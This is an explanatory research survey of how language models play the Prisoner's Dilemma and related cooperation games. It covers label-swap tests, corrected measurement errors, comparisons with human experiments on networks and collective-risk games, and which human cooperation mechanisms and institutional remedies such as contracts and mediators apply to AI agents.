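The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so models have trained on a lot of advice about how to play it. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested whether they follow this advice even when it no longer fits. In one version of the game, the moves "cooperate" and "defect" had their usual consequences. In the other, Ong swapped them, so that the only player to choose "cooperate" went free and the only player to choose "defect" got five years in prison. A player who goes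 by the payoffs should therefore swap words too, whether it wants to help its partner or exploit them.

Ong tried this with three wordings. The first named the game. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the usual words for the moves. The third, a neutral version, replaced these with players who lose dollars by choosing X or Y. The table shows the share of first-round choices that were "defect" (Y in the neutral version) before and after the swap.

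| Model | Game named | Name removed | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, answering at once | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When Ong named the game but used "cooperate" for the selfish move, the models chose "cooperate" every time. Their sample explanations mentioned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating, and didn't take the word's changed meaning into account. With neutral wording, both models mostly followed the payoffs.

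Even with the name removed, GPT-4o sometimes recognized the game from its description, then mistook the new rules for the old ones. Reasoning may have made this worse, but with 20 runs per condition, the difference between 35% and 70% is only seven games. The neutral prompt also changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the references to prisoners or the words "cooperate" and "defect" did more harm. Both models are now old, and Ong didn't test any reasoning models.

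Familiarity can also lead a model to misread a different game. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 often described other two-player games as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suggested that it did so because the Prisoner's Dilemma appears so often in training text.

A model can play sensibly just by following advice it has memorised from textbooks. The usual advice is to defect in a one-shot game and start by cooperating in a repeated one, and many recent models do this. Pal and colleagues used neutral wording to make the game harder to recognise, but they kept its most familiar payoffs, so their results can't fully distinguish a model that understands why repetition matters from one that only knows the standard answer.

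### When the record is wrong

Researchers have sometimes analysed moves that the model never made. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) describe several such errors in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, a correction of their earlier paper. They had seven models play several games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Some reasoning models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the program recorded these empty answers as defections.

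This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by the model Kimi K2 Thinking, or 78%. In the uncorrected record, cooperation across all models fell to 76%. Counting only the answers that models gave, cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and still about 90% in rounds 11 to 15. The true figure might be even higher, because some of those answers came from models whose partner appeared to defect but had failed to answer.

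Kimi K2 mostly failed to answer, but the error also made it look like an effective strategist, because defecting against cooperative partners earns a lot of points. The earlier paper credited it with "strategic defection timing", a claim that Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn.

The earlier paper also made a mistake in interpreting cooperation. It compared the models' play with the prediction for a game whose last possible round is known, where backward induction leads to defection in every round. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models had no known last round to reason back from, so their cooperation was not evidence against backward induction.

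A third error in the earlier paper made it appear that two rewordings of a bluffing game's rules had eliminated bluffing. The analysis looked for information that was missing from the records of the reworded games and reported the missing results as zero. After the correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three wordings, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original wording and 67% and 65% under the other two. The reason for GPT-4o-mini's change is unclear, because only the original prompt used the word "bluff" and there were just ten games per condition.

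The study by Han and colleagues has a milder version of the first problem. If a model gave no usable answer after three attempts, their program recorded a defection. A check flagged any run in which this happened more than 2% of the time, and a 2% rate is far too low to explain Grok's change of 64 points.

### Better tests

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy:

| Problem | Better design | Remaining difficulty |
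|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the game | Use neutral names and unfamiliar payoffs, and swap the consequences of the moves | The model may still work out which game it is |
| The size of the numbers affects play | Use several scales, and a version that ranks the outcomes in words | The story and persona don't scale |
| The story affects play | Combine each story with several games, and tell the model its partner's move | Some of the effect may be reasonable |
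| Translations differ | Check that the goal and payoffs match in every language | Accurate translations can have different associations |
| Failed answers count as moves | Keep the raw answers, and report failures separately | The answers that remain may be unrepresentative |
| The theoretical prediction is for another game | Work out the prediction from the exact prompt | The model may make assumptions that the prompt doesn't state |

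*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should run checks like these before drawing any scientific conclusion. Its experiments test one Prisoner's Dilemma described in plain, moral and risk-related terms, and vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds. Some findings do hold up under such checks. For example, Akata and colleagues report that their models' patterns of play in repeated games were stable.

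Comparisons made with a single prompt are usually more reliable than the cooperation rates, because any bias from the wording is present on both sides. But these comparisons can still mislead. Claude's and Gemini's responses to the word "selfish" reversed when only the units changed, so important comparisons need repeating under several wordings.

Pal et al. and Tewolde et al. used different prompts, and both found a difference between one-shot and repeated games. This is modest evidence that the difference reflects the game rather than its wording. The evidence would be stronger if the difference also appeared in an unfamiliar game where the textbook advice would be wrong.

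## Do language models reproduce human play?

Simulated participants cost much less than real ones, so some researchers now use language models in place of people in experiments on cooperation. Whether this works depends on which features of human play the models have to reproduce: the average rate of cooperation, how that rate changes over time, how much players differ from one another, or how people react when an experimenter changes the payoffs, the partners or the length of the game. A model can match people on any one of these and fail on the rest. To predict the effect of a new rule or incentive, researchers need a model that reacts to changes as people do.

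### What people do

People cooperate more when they are more likely to meet again, but mostly after some practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Experience | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
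| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

A model that hardly reacts to the continuation probability differs greatly from experienced players, but less from beginners. For a fair comparison, researchers have to state which group they are comparing the model with.

Many people also cooperate only if others do. In the control group of a brain-stimulation study, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 54% of participants were conditional cooperators and 21% were free riders. The group's average contribution to a public good fell from 4.93 in the first round to 3.14 in the tenth.

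Contributions can fall much more steeply. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* describes an experiment in which the average fell from 6.53 tokens to 1.07 over 27 rounds. The average doesn't describe all the participants well, because at least half gave nothing from round 3 onwards, while 21% were still giving something in the last round.

Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. As *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* explains, conditional cooperators may become disappointed in the other players, or people may learn what is in their own interest. Both explanations predict that average contributions fall, so a model that reproduces the fall may not reproduce its cause.

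### How an average can mislead

Imagine three groups of ten players, where each group averages 40% cooperation over a long game. An experimenter tries two changes. One removes everyone who cooperates less than 20% of the time, and the other surrounds each player with neighbours who always cooperate.

| Group | Average at first | After removing rare cooperators | With cooperative neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
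| Four players always cooperate and six never do | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Everyone cooperates at random 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone's chance of cooperating is 20%, plus half the share of neighbours who just cooperated | 40% | 40% | 70% |

Nobody could tell from the original 40% which change would work.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used six language models from 2024 and early 2025 to repeat a 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó.

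| Chance of another round | People | Average of the models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 33.3% | 0%, 100% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 1.6%, 100% |
| 75% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 0.8%, 98.7% |

In the last row the averages for people and models are almost identical, but DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated and Claude 3.5 almost always did, so a different choice of six models would have given a different average. The averages differ in the other rows, because people cooperated much more as the chance of another round rose, while the models barely changed.

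Wording explains part of the gap in the first row. In the same one-round game, Claude 3.5 cooperated every time when the prompt gave a 0% chance of another round, but 37.5% of the time when the prompt described the game as lasting one round.

### A network experiment, with people and with models

The most detailed of these comparisons starts from an experiment by Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a lattice, a regular grid with four neighbours each, and 604 people on an irregular network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, players chose one move to use with all their neighbours. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing from a neighbour who defected, whatever the player did. S and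 P were therefore equal, which made the game a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) reports that cooperation among people on a lattice fell from about 60% to about 35% over 52 rounds, and settled at a similar level on an irregular network. People in such experiments tend to be "moody" conditional cooperators, who respond to their neighbours' cooperation only if they have just cooperated themselves.

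In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) put language models in the same positions on the same networks. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families. The prompts followed the instructions given to people and called the moves green and brown. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own earnings. They also told the agents, falsely, that their neighbours were human, and they say this had a substantial effect on behaviour.

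The nine models cooperated at very different rates. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a version of Llama 4 for everything else because it came closest to the human results on the lattice. Its match with the human average is weaker evidence than it seems because they picked the closest of nine models. The individual patterns are a fairer test because they were not used to choose the model.

Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the experiment. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two networks gave similar results. The next table compares average cooperation and the spread between individuals, measured by the standard deviation of their cooperation rates in percentage points. Rows marked "changing" show games in which the researchers shuffled the connections every round.

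| Network | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Irregular, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Irregular, changing | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The simulated players were far too alike in three of the four conditions. If every agent on the fixed lattice had cooperated at random 29.1% of the time, chance would have produced a spread of about 6.3 points over 52 rounds. Llama 4's spread was 6.9, so its agents showed almost no sign of lasting differences. The fixed irregular network was the exception, but some of the variety there probably came from the network, because copies of one model can behave differently when one has 2 neighbours and another has 16.

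Giving the agents different personas, such as a student, or varying the randomness of their answers made little difference. Qwen3 32B also produced too narrow a spread. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' strategies were more concentrated than people's.

Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. Among players on the fixed lattice who had just cooperated, this probability differed between Llama 4 and people by 39 percentage points on average. Among those who had just defected, a larger share of cooperating neighbours had the opposite effect on Llama 4 to the one it had on people.

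Some of the human participants may have been choosing at random, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with random players. This reduced the error on the fixed lattice from 39 points to 25, which is still large. It also brought the round-to-round changes in cooperation closer to those of humans on both fixed networks. That improvement may be partly luck, since random choices are unrelated to when people cooperate more, and the researchers chose 20% after trying several values.

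### Fixed and changing partners

In the network results, people cooperated about 8 points less on both the lattice and the irregular network when neighbours changed every round. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points less on the lattice but 5 points more on the irregular network.

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found a clearer effect in humans. In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, each player had two neighbours in a ring and could pay to benefit both of them. Each neighbour received six times what the player paid per neighbour. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when players kept their positions and declined when the experimenters shuffled them.

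An online experiment with 1,163 people varied the number of neighbours and the ratio of benefit to cost. Cooperation was stable only when the ratio was larger than the number of neighbours. In those cases, cooperators formed clusters and benefited from each other's help.

Most earlier network experiments hadn't met this condition, which may be why fixed networks didn't help in them. The lattice experiment with 625 people did meet it, and cooperation declined anyway. Rand and colleagues point out that this experiment ran each network only once. A model that matches its results has therefore matched only one run of each network, and another group of people might have behaved differently.

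*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each prompted to pretend to be a human participant. GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours were shuffled than when they stayed fixed, the reverse of the human result. In the 15-round games, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the benefits or the number of neighbours, while GPT-4 cooperated most when it had few neighbours and the benefits were large.

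*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small study, compared five open models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen stayed above 87% in both conditions. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. But memory also differed between the conditions. With changing partners, the models had no record of a particular opponent's moves, and their opponents had no memory at all.

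The models in both studies are weak by current standards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old in 2024, and most of the models Gao and Raffo tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Experiments by Pal, Tewolde and their colleagues showed that many newer models do distinguish sharply between one-shot and repeated games. They might also handle changing partners more as people do, but someone would have to rerun the human experiments with them to find out.

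### A shared risk

Newer models can still fail to respond to a change that matters a great deal to people. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested five models of the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers. The game was a collective-risk dilemma, a public goods game in which the group tries to prevent a loss.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half.

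In the original human experiment, which Huynh and colleagues cite but did not rerun, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it in every game at every level of risk. The table shows how many units each model contributed on average when playing with copies of itself, first with the usual prompt and then with an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

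| Model | Usual prompt, no risk | Usual prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

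With the usual prompt, all the models except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. A player who strongly dislikes risk might reasonably do this even at a 10% risk. But four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, which lost them units and helped nobody. When the prompt stated the goal, Claude and Gemini mostly stopped doing this, and only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a small amount at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

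When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT separately which course paid more, the models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk. They still contributed about the same amount at low and high risk, so an inability to work out the odds doesn't fully explain how they played. Asking a model about a game is therefore not a substitute for watching it play.

Qwen failed differently. Its players usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at about 108. Its groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although their average contribution was close to an equal share. Human contributions to public goods also tend to decline, but gradually rather than all at once in the last round.

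### When models can stand in for people

Language models can help researchers prepare a human experiment by finding unclear instructions, testing software and picking out conditions worth studying. The people who later take part will expose any mistakes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also think a model may be good enough to forecast a group average under conditions similar to those where it has already matched people.

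Predicting how people would react to a new incentive is much harder. Before researchers rely on a model for this, it should correctly predict human reactions to similar changes, in experiments that weren't used to choose the model or the prompt. None of the models in these studies has passed such a test, though few of the studies used the most capable models available. Researchers who care about differences between people also need to check whether the model's responses vary as much as people's do, because running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that model's behavior and isn't equivalent to testing a thousand participants.

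## Which explanations of human cooperation apply to AI agents?

Biologists and social scientists have several explanations of why people cooperate, and each applies only under certain conditions. For example, relatives help each other because they share genes, and neighbours help each other because they will meet again. AI agents meet some of these conditions only if somebody sets them up to.

### Five rules

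*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) compares five explanations in one game. A cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to raise another player's by b, while a defector changes neither payoff. If b is larger than c, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors get higher payoffs, so they leave more offspring or attract more imitators, and cooperators eventually disappear. Each explanation describes a way for cooperators to receive more help, on average, than defectors do.

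| Explanation | Why cooperators benefit | Condition | If helping costs 1 and gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives probably carry the same genes | r > c/b, where r is the chance of sharing a gene | Help a brother (1/2) but not a cousin (1/8) |
| Direct reciprocity | The same partner can return the help | w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again | w must be above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others help players with a good reputation | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | q must be above 1/3 |
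| Network reciprocity | Cooperators form clusters and help each other | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | Cooperative groups grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n must be less than twice m |

The rule for direct reciprocity is the same as the threshold for the continuation probability, because (T − R) / (T − P) = c/b. The rule for indirect reciprocity follows from a similar comparison. Suppose everyone helps except when they know that their partner is a defector. A cooperator then gets b − c from each encounter. A defector avoids the cost but receives help only from partners who don't know its reputation, so it averages b(1 − q). Cooperating is better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

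### Memory and identity

Both kinds of reciprocity require players who persist. In *How is human cooperation different?*, Melis and Semmann (2010) call help an "investment" if it initially leaves the giver worse off and benefits only the recipient. An investment benefits the giver only if the giver is still there to receive the return.

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone saves a record and puts it in the next prompt. Researchers do this in experiments with repeated games; Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, showed each model the last three rounds. A deployed agent can reciprocate only if its developer or user has given it a similar record.

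The agent's partners must also be able to recognise it. An agent that cheats could return under a new account. If a developer updates the model behind an existing account, the account's record may be a poor guide to the new model, since successive models can play very differently.

Indirect reciprocity might suit AI agents better than people in one respect. Nowak points out that it is cognitively demanding, because people have to keep track of how others treat each other and gossip about it. A language model can read a stranger's whole history in seconds, so q, the probability of knowing the stranger's reputation, could be close to 1 if accurate records exist.

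But players also need a shared way of judging those records. Suppose Ann cheats Bob, and Carol later refuses to help Ann. Anyone who sees only Carol's refusal may take her for a defector and refuse to help her. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, describe a norm that solves this problem. A player earns a good reputation by helping a good player or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation otherwise. Carol therefore keeps her good reputation. In their simulations, this norm emerged through natural selection and mutation.

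### Selection by customers

Nowak's rules also assume that successful strategies spread. Among AI agents, this happens when customers switch to agents that serve them well and developers build on models that sell. Nowak counts cultural copying as a form of reproduction, so this kind of selection could in principle favor cooperation, depending on which agents customers compare.

Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection using results from their collective-risk game, in which six players try to fill a common pool and may lose their savings if it falls short. Within any one group, players who contribute less can expect to end up with more than the others, even if their low contributions make the whole group fail. When the simulated population was a single group of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last contribution. They then averaged the models' rates of success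 in reaching the target, weighting each model by how common selection would make it. At a 90% risk of loss, the average was 47%, compared with 76% if all five models were equally common.

When 30 agents were mixed at random into groups, selection at moderate and high risk favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly an equal share. This is probably partly because an agent that ruins its own group can then fall behind agents in more successful groups. A customer who judges an agent only by whether it beat the others in its group may therefore reward free-riding.

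Group selection suggests the remedy of keeping or discarding whole teams of agents based on how well each team does. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues that tried something similar with prompts. The prompts evolved towards defection when they competed individually, but competition between groups kept them prosocial.

Network reciprocity is less promising. Its models assume that players imitate neighbours who are doing better, but *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) notes that people in experiments did not do this. Customers who switch to the best-performing agent do imitate success, but they choose from the whole market, so there is no reason for cooperative agents to end up next to each other.

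For kin selection, the obvious counterparts of relatives are copies of one model, which are more alike than any siblings. But when one copy helps another, the tendency to help spreads only if the second copy's success leads someone to run more copies.

### Punishment and norms

People also give blood to strangers and pay taxes, which kinship and direct reciprocity can't easily explain. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) argues that reciprocity works between pairs but tends to collapse in larger groups. On their account, large-scale cooperation depends on social norms, which communities enforce through reputation and punishment. Institutions such as marriage or markets are packages of these norms.

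Nowak doesn't count punishment as a separate explanation, because every evolutionary model of punishment he knew of relied on another mechanism, such as reputation or group selection. As in the multi-step games, each player would rather leave the punishing to others, but Henrich and Muthukrishna describe several solutions. For example, a group can appoint one punisher, or its members can punish only after enough of them have signalled that they will take part.

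Some societies let people gain from punishing rule-breakers, so they don't need anyone to punish at a loss. In a Fijian village that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, people who break the rules lose their protection from others. After one family repeatedly worked on Sundays, somebody stole their cooking pots and crops and burned one of their fields, and the other villagers did nothing about it.

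Such differences also show up in experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. More than 70% of non-student American participants rejected an offer of 10%, compared with 15% of the Fijian villagers. The villagers still made fairly high offers. So there is no single human system of enforcement to copy for AI agents.

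In *Punish and Voice*, which combines computer simulations with laboratory experiments, communicating a norm raised cooperation, and material punishment helped maintain it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms. In the collective-risk game, most of them contributed an equal share even when there was no risk, which looks more like following a norm than responding to incentives.

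It is harder to see how punishment would work on AI agents. Most people want to avoid losing money to a fine, but an AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its owner pays the fine. This changes the agent's behavior only if the agent is trying to protect the owner's money, or if the owner or developer alters the agent afterwards.

### Who is the player?

A café owner might have an AI agent buy coffee beans from a roaster every week. The café can pay in full or invent a complaint to get a discount, and the roaster can send fresh beans or stale ones. Cooperating costs each side €20 and is worth €60 to the other. Each therefore gains €40 in a week when both cooperate, and nothing when both defect.

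Suppose there is a 90% chance of another order each week, and the roaster never cooperates again after a false complaint. Honest dealing is then worth 40 / (1 − 0.9) = €400 to the café, and cheating immediately is worth €60. However, it isn't obvious who the players in this game are.

| Possible player | What it stands to gain or lose | Will it deal with the roaster again? |
|---|---|---|
| The café owner, who is the principal | All the money in the example | Yes, with 90% probability each week |
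| The running instance that places this order | Nothing of its own | No, if each order gets a new instance |
| The model | Future use, if its results affect which model people choose | Yes, perhaps on behalf of many cafés |
| The developer | Sales and reputation | Only through its customers |

Direct reciprocity gives the instance no reason to cooperate, because w, the probability of another round, is 0 for it. For the owner, w is 0.9, far above the threshold of one third, so direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation. Whether the game is one-shot or repeated therefore depends on whose payoffs the agent pursues, and over what period.

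An owner who writes "get the lowest price on this order" has told the agent to treat the order as a one-shot game, and may lose €340 as a result. Many language models cooperate in repeated games and defect in one-shot games with the same payoffs, so leaving future orders out of the prompt could change whether the agent cooperates. For most purposes, the matrix should contain the owner's payoffs, because the owner bears the cost if the roaster retaliates. The theory then predicts the agent's behavior only if the agent faithfully pursues those payoffs.

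Agents that use the same model may share a reputation. If the roaster catches one café's agent lying, it may become suspicious of every café that uses that model. The café owners are then in a public goods game, because each can profit from a false complaint while the damage to the model's reputation falls on all of them. The developer could protect that reputation by training the model never to make false complaints, but some owners might then switch to a competitor whose model is willing to make them.

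### Delegating the decision

People may also make different choices when they hand a dilemma over to an agent. In a collective-risk game experiment published in 2022 by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, and cited by Huynh and colleagues, those who delegated to artificial agents succeeded more often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment. Someone who has handed over every move in advance can't give in to temptation halfway through, or stop contributing because they feel betrayed.

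This result is encouraging, but the agents in that experiment were simple programs with fixed rules. A café owner who gives a language model a goal, such as saving money, commits to much less, because the goal leaves open whether the model will cheat.

### Four remedies

A designer who can't rely on an agent's motives can try to change the game. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, using the six models that mostly defected in one-shot games. They again told each model to maximise its own points.

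Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three games. In a three-player public goods game, contributions were multiplied by 1.5. In a trust game, an investor decided whether to hand over more money while a partner decided whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5. If both choose $5, each earns $5, but if one drops to $4, that seller earns $6 and the other earns $2. Undercutting is profitable at every price above $2, so self-interested reasoning leads both sellers to $2.

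Tewolde and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. One remedy was repetition, in which a model kept the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round. Another was reputation, in which it met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller version of the record also included the games of the partner's former partners, and of those partners' own former partners.

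Under mediation, players can delegate their move to a mediator whose rule is public. A good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better.

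A contract moves points between players according to what they do. Suppose that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 2 points:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment of more than 1 point would make cooperation the dominant move.

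The models had to write the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. Each player proposed a set of rules or a contract, and all the players voted to choose one. Players could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each remedy can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, this requires that further rounds be likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the proofs don't show which remedy will work best with real models. The next table gives the results across all four games. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results of a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common.

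| Remedy | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The order of the top three is uncertain, because the margin of error is 0.14 for repetition and 0.08 for mediation. After selection, the three are nearly equal. Reputation is more clearly weak, though this may be true only of these particular versions of it.

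### Why changing partners hurt

Repetition and reputation both rely on players reacting to past behavior. But the models' average score fell by 45% when partners changed every round and each model saw only its partner's own record. The score fell further when the models saw a fuller record, even though that record contains the information needed to tell a player who cheated from one who punished a cheater.

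The models seem to have used the records badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. If they treated justified and unjustified defections alike, each punishment would have made the punisher look like a cheat, as in the example of Ann and Carol. A shared norm such as stern-judging might have prevented this, but Tewolde and colleagues did not give the models one.

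Under reputation, all the models except the two versions of Gemini also free-rode or undercut their partners in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Uncertainty about what the other players intended appeared in the models' written reasoning for 58% of their decisions under reputation. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can ruin the outcome for everyone.

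Contracts and mediation require much less of each player. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that they worked better because they are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives openly, and with a mediator, each player only has to decide whether to delegate. Voting on proposals also helped, because one competent proposal can be enough for the whole group. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

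Mediation did slightly worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. Selection removed most of that difference by making the weaker models rarer.

### Institutions or motives?

These results support the idea that institutions will transfer to AI agents more easily than human motives. Artificial guilt worked in the Cleanup game only when most of the group had it, whereas a contract applies to every player who accepts it, whatever their motives. Tewolde makes this argument for platforms where agents from many companies interact, since the platform's designer can set the rules but doesn't control the agents' goals.

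Selection also favors this approach, because it raised scores under repetition, mediation and contracts but lowered them when there was no remedy.

But somebody has to design and enforce the institution. In CoopEval, a program tracked every move and transferred the points automatically. In the café example, a contract that makes a cheater pay the other side more than €20 would make cooperation the dominant move, but someone has to find out whether the beans were stale. With a €30 penalty and no false accusations, an inspector must catch more than two thirds of the cheating for the contract to work. One advantage of relying on motives instead is that an agent that won't cheat doesn't need an inspector.

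Whoever designs the rules can also design them badly or selfishly. Henrich and Muthukrishna note that the mechanisms behind cooperative norms can sustain harmful norms equally well, and that powerful people may push for norms that benefit themselves. Even the voluntary contracts in CoopEval did not benefit the models equally. The version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

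Institutions of this kind also work by changing payoffs, so they only work if agents respond to payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Huynh and colleagues' usual prompt for the collective-risk game gave no such goal. They placed single models among five programs that always contributed the maximum. After the pool had reached its target, when further contributions could achieve nothing, Grok 4.20 contributed another 16 units per game on average and Qwen3-235B contributed another 8. A well-designed contract might have little effect on agents like these unless their owners also gave them a clear goal.

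## What if the players are copies or can read each other's code?

Suppose two identical copies of an AI agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They have the same instructions, see the same description of the game and never randomise, so they will make the same move, and both know it. They have no contract and no reputation at stake.

One copy can't defect while the other cooperates, so neither can get 5 or 0. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which seems like a good reason to cooperate. But the dominance argument still seems to apply, since defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. Philosophers have argued for decades about which argument is right. People never meet an exact copy of themselves, but AI agents can, because a developer can run the same program any number of times.

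### The best news or the best effect

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's explanation that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum. Each should therefore compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this reasoning superrationality.

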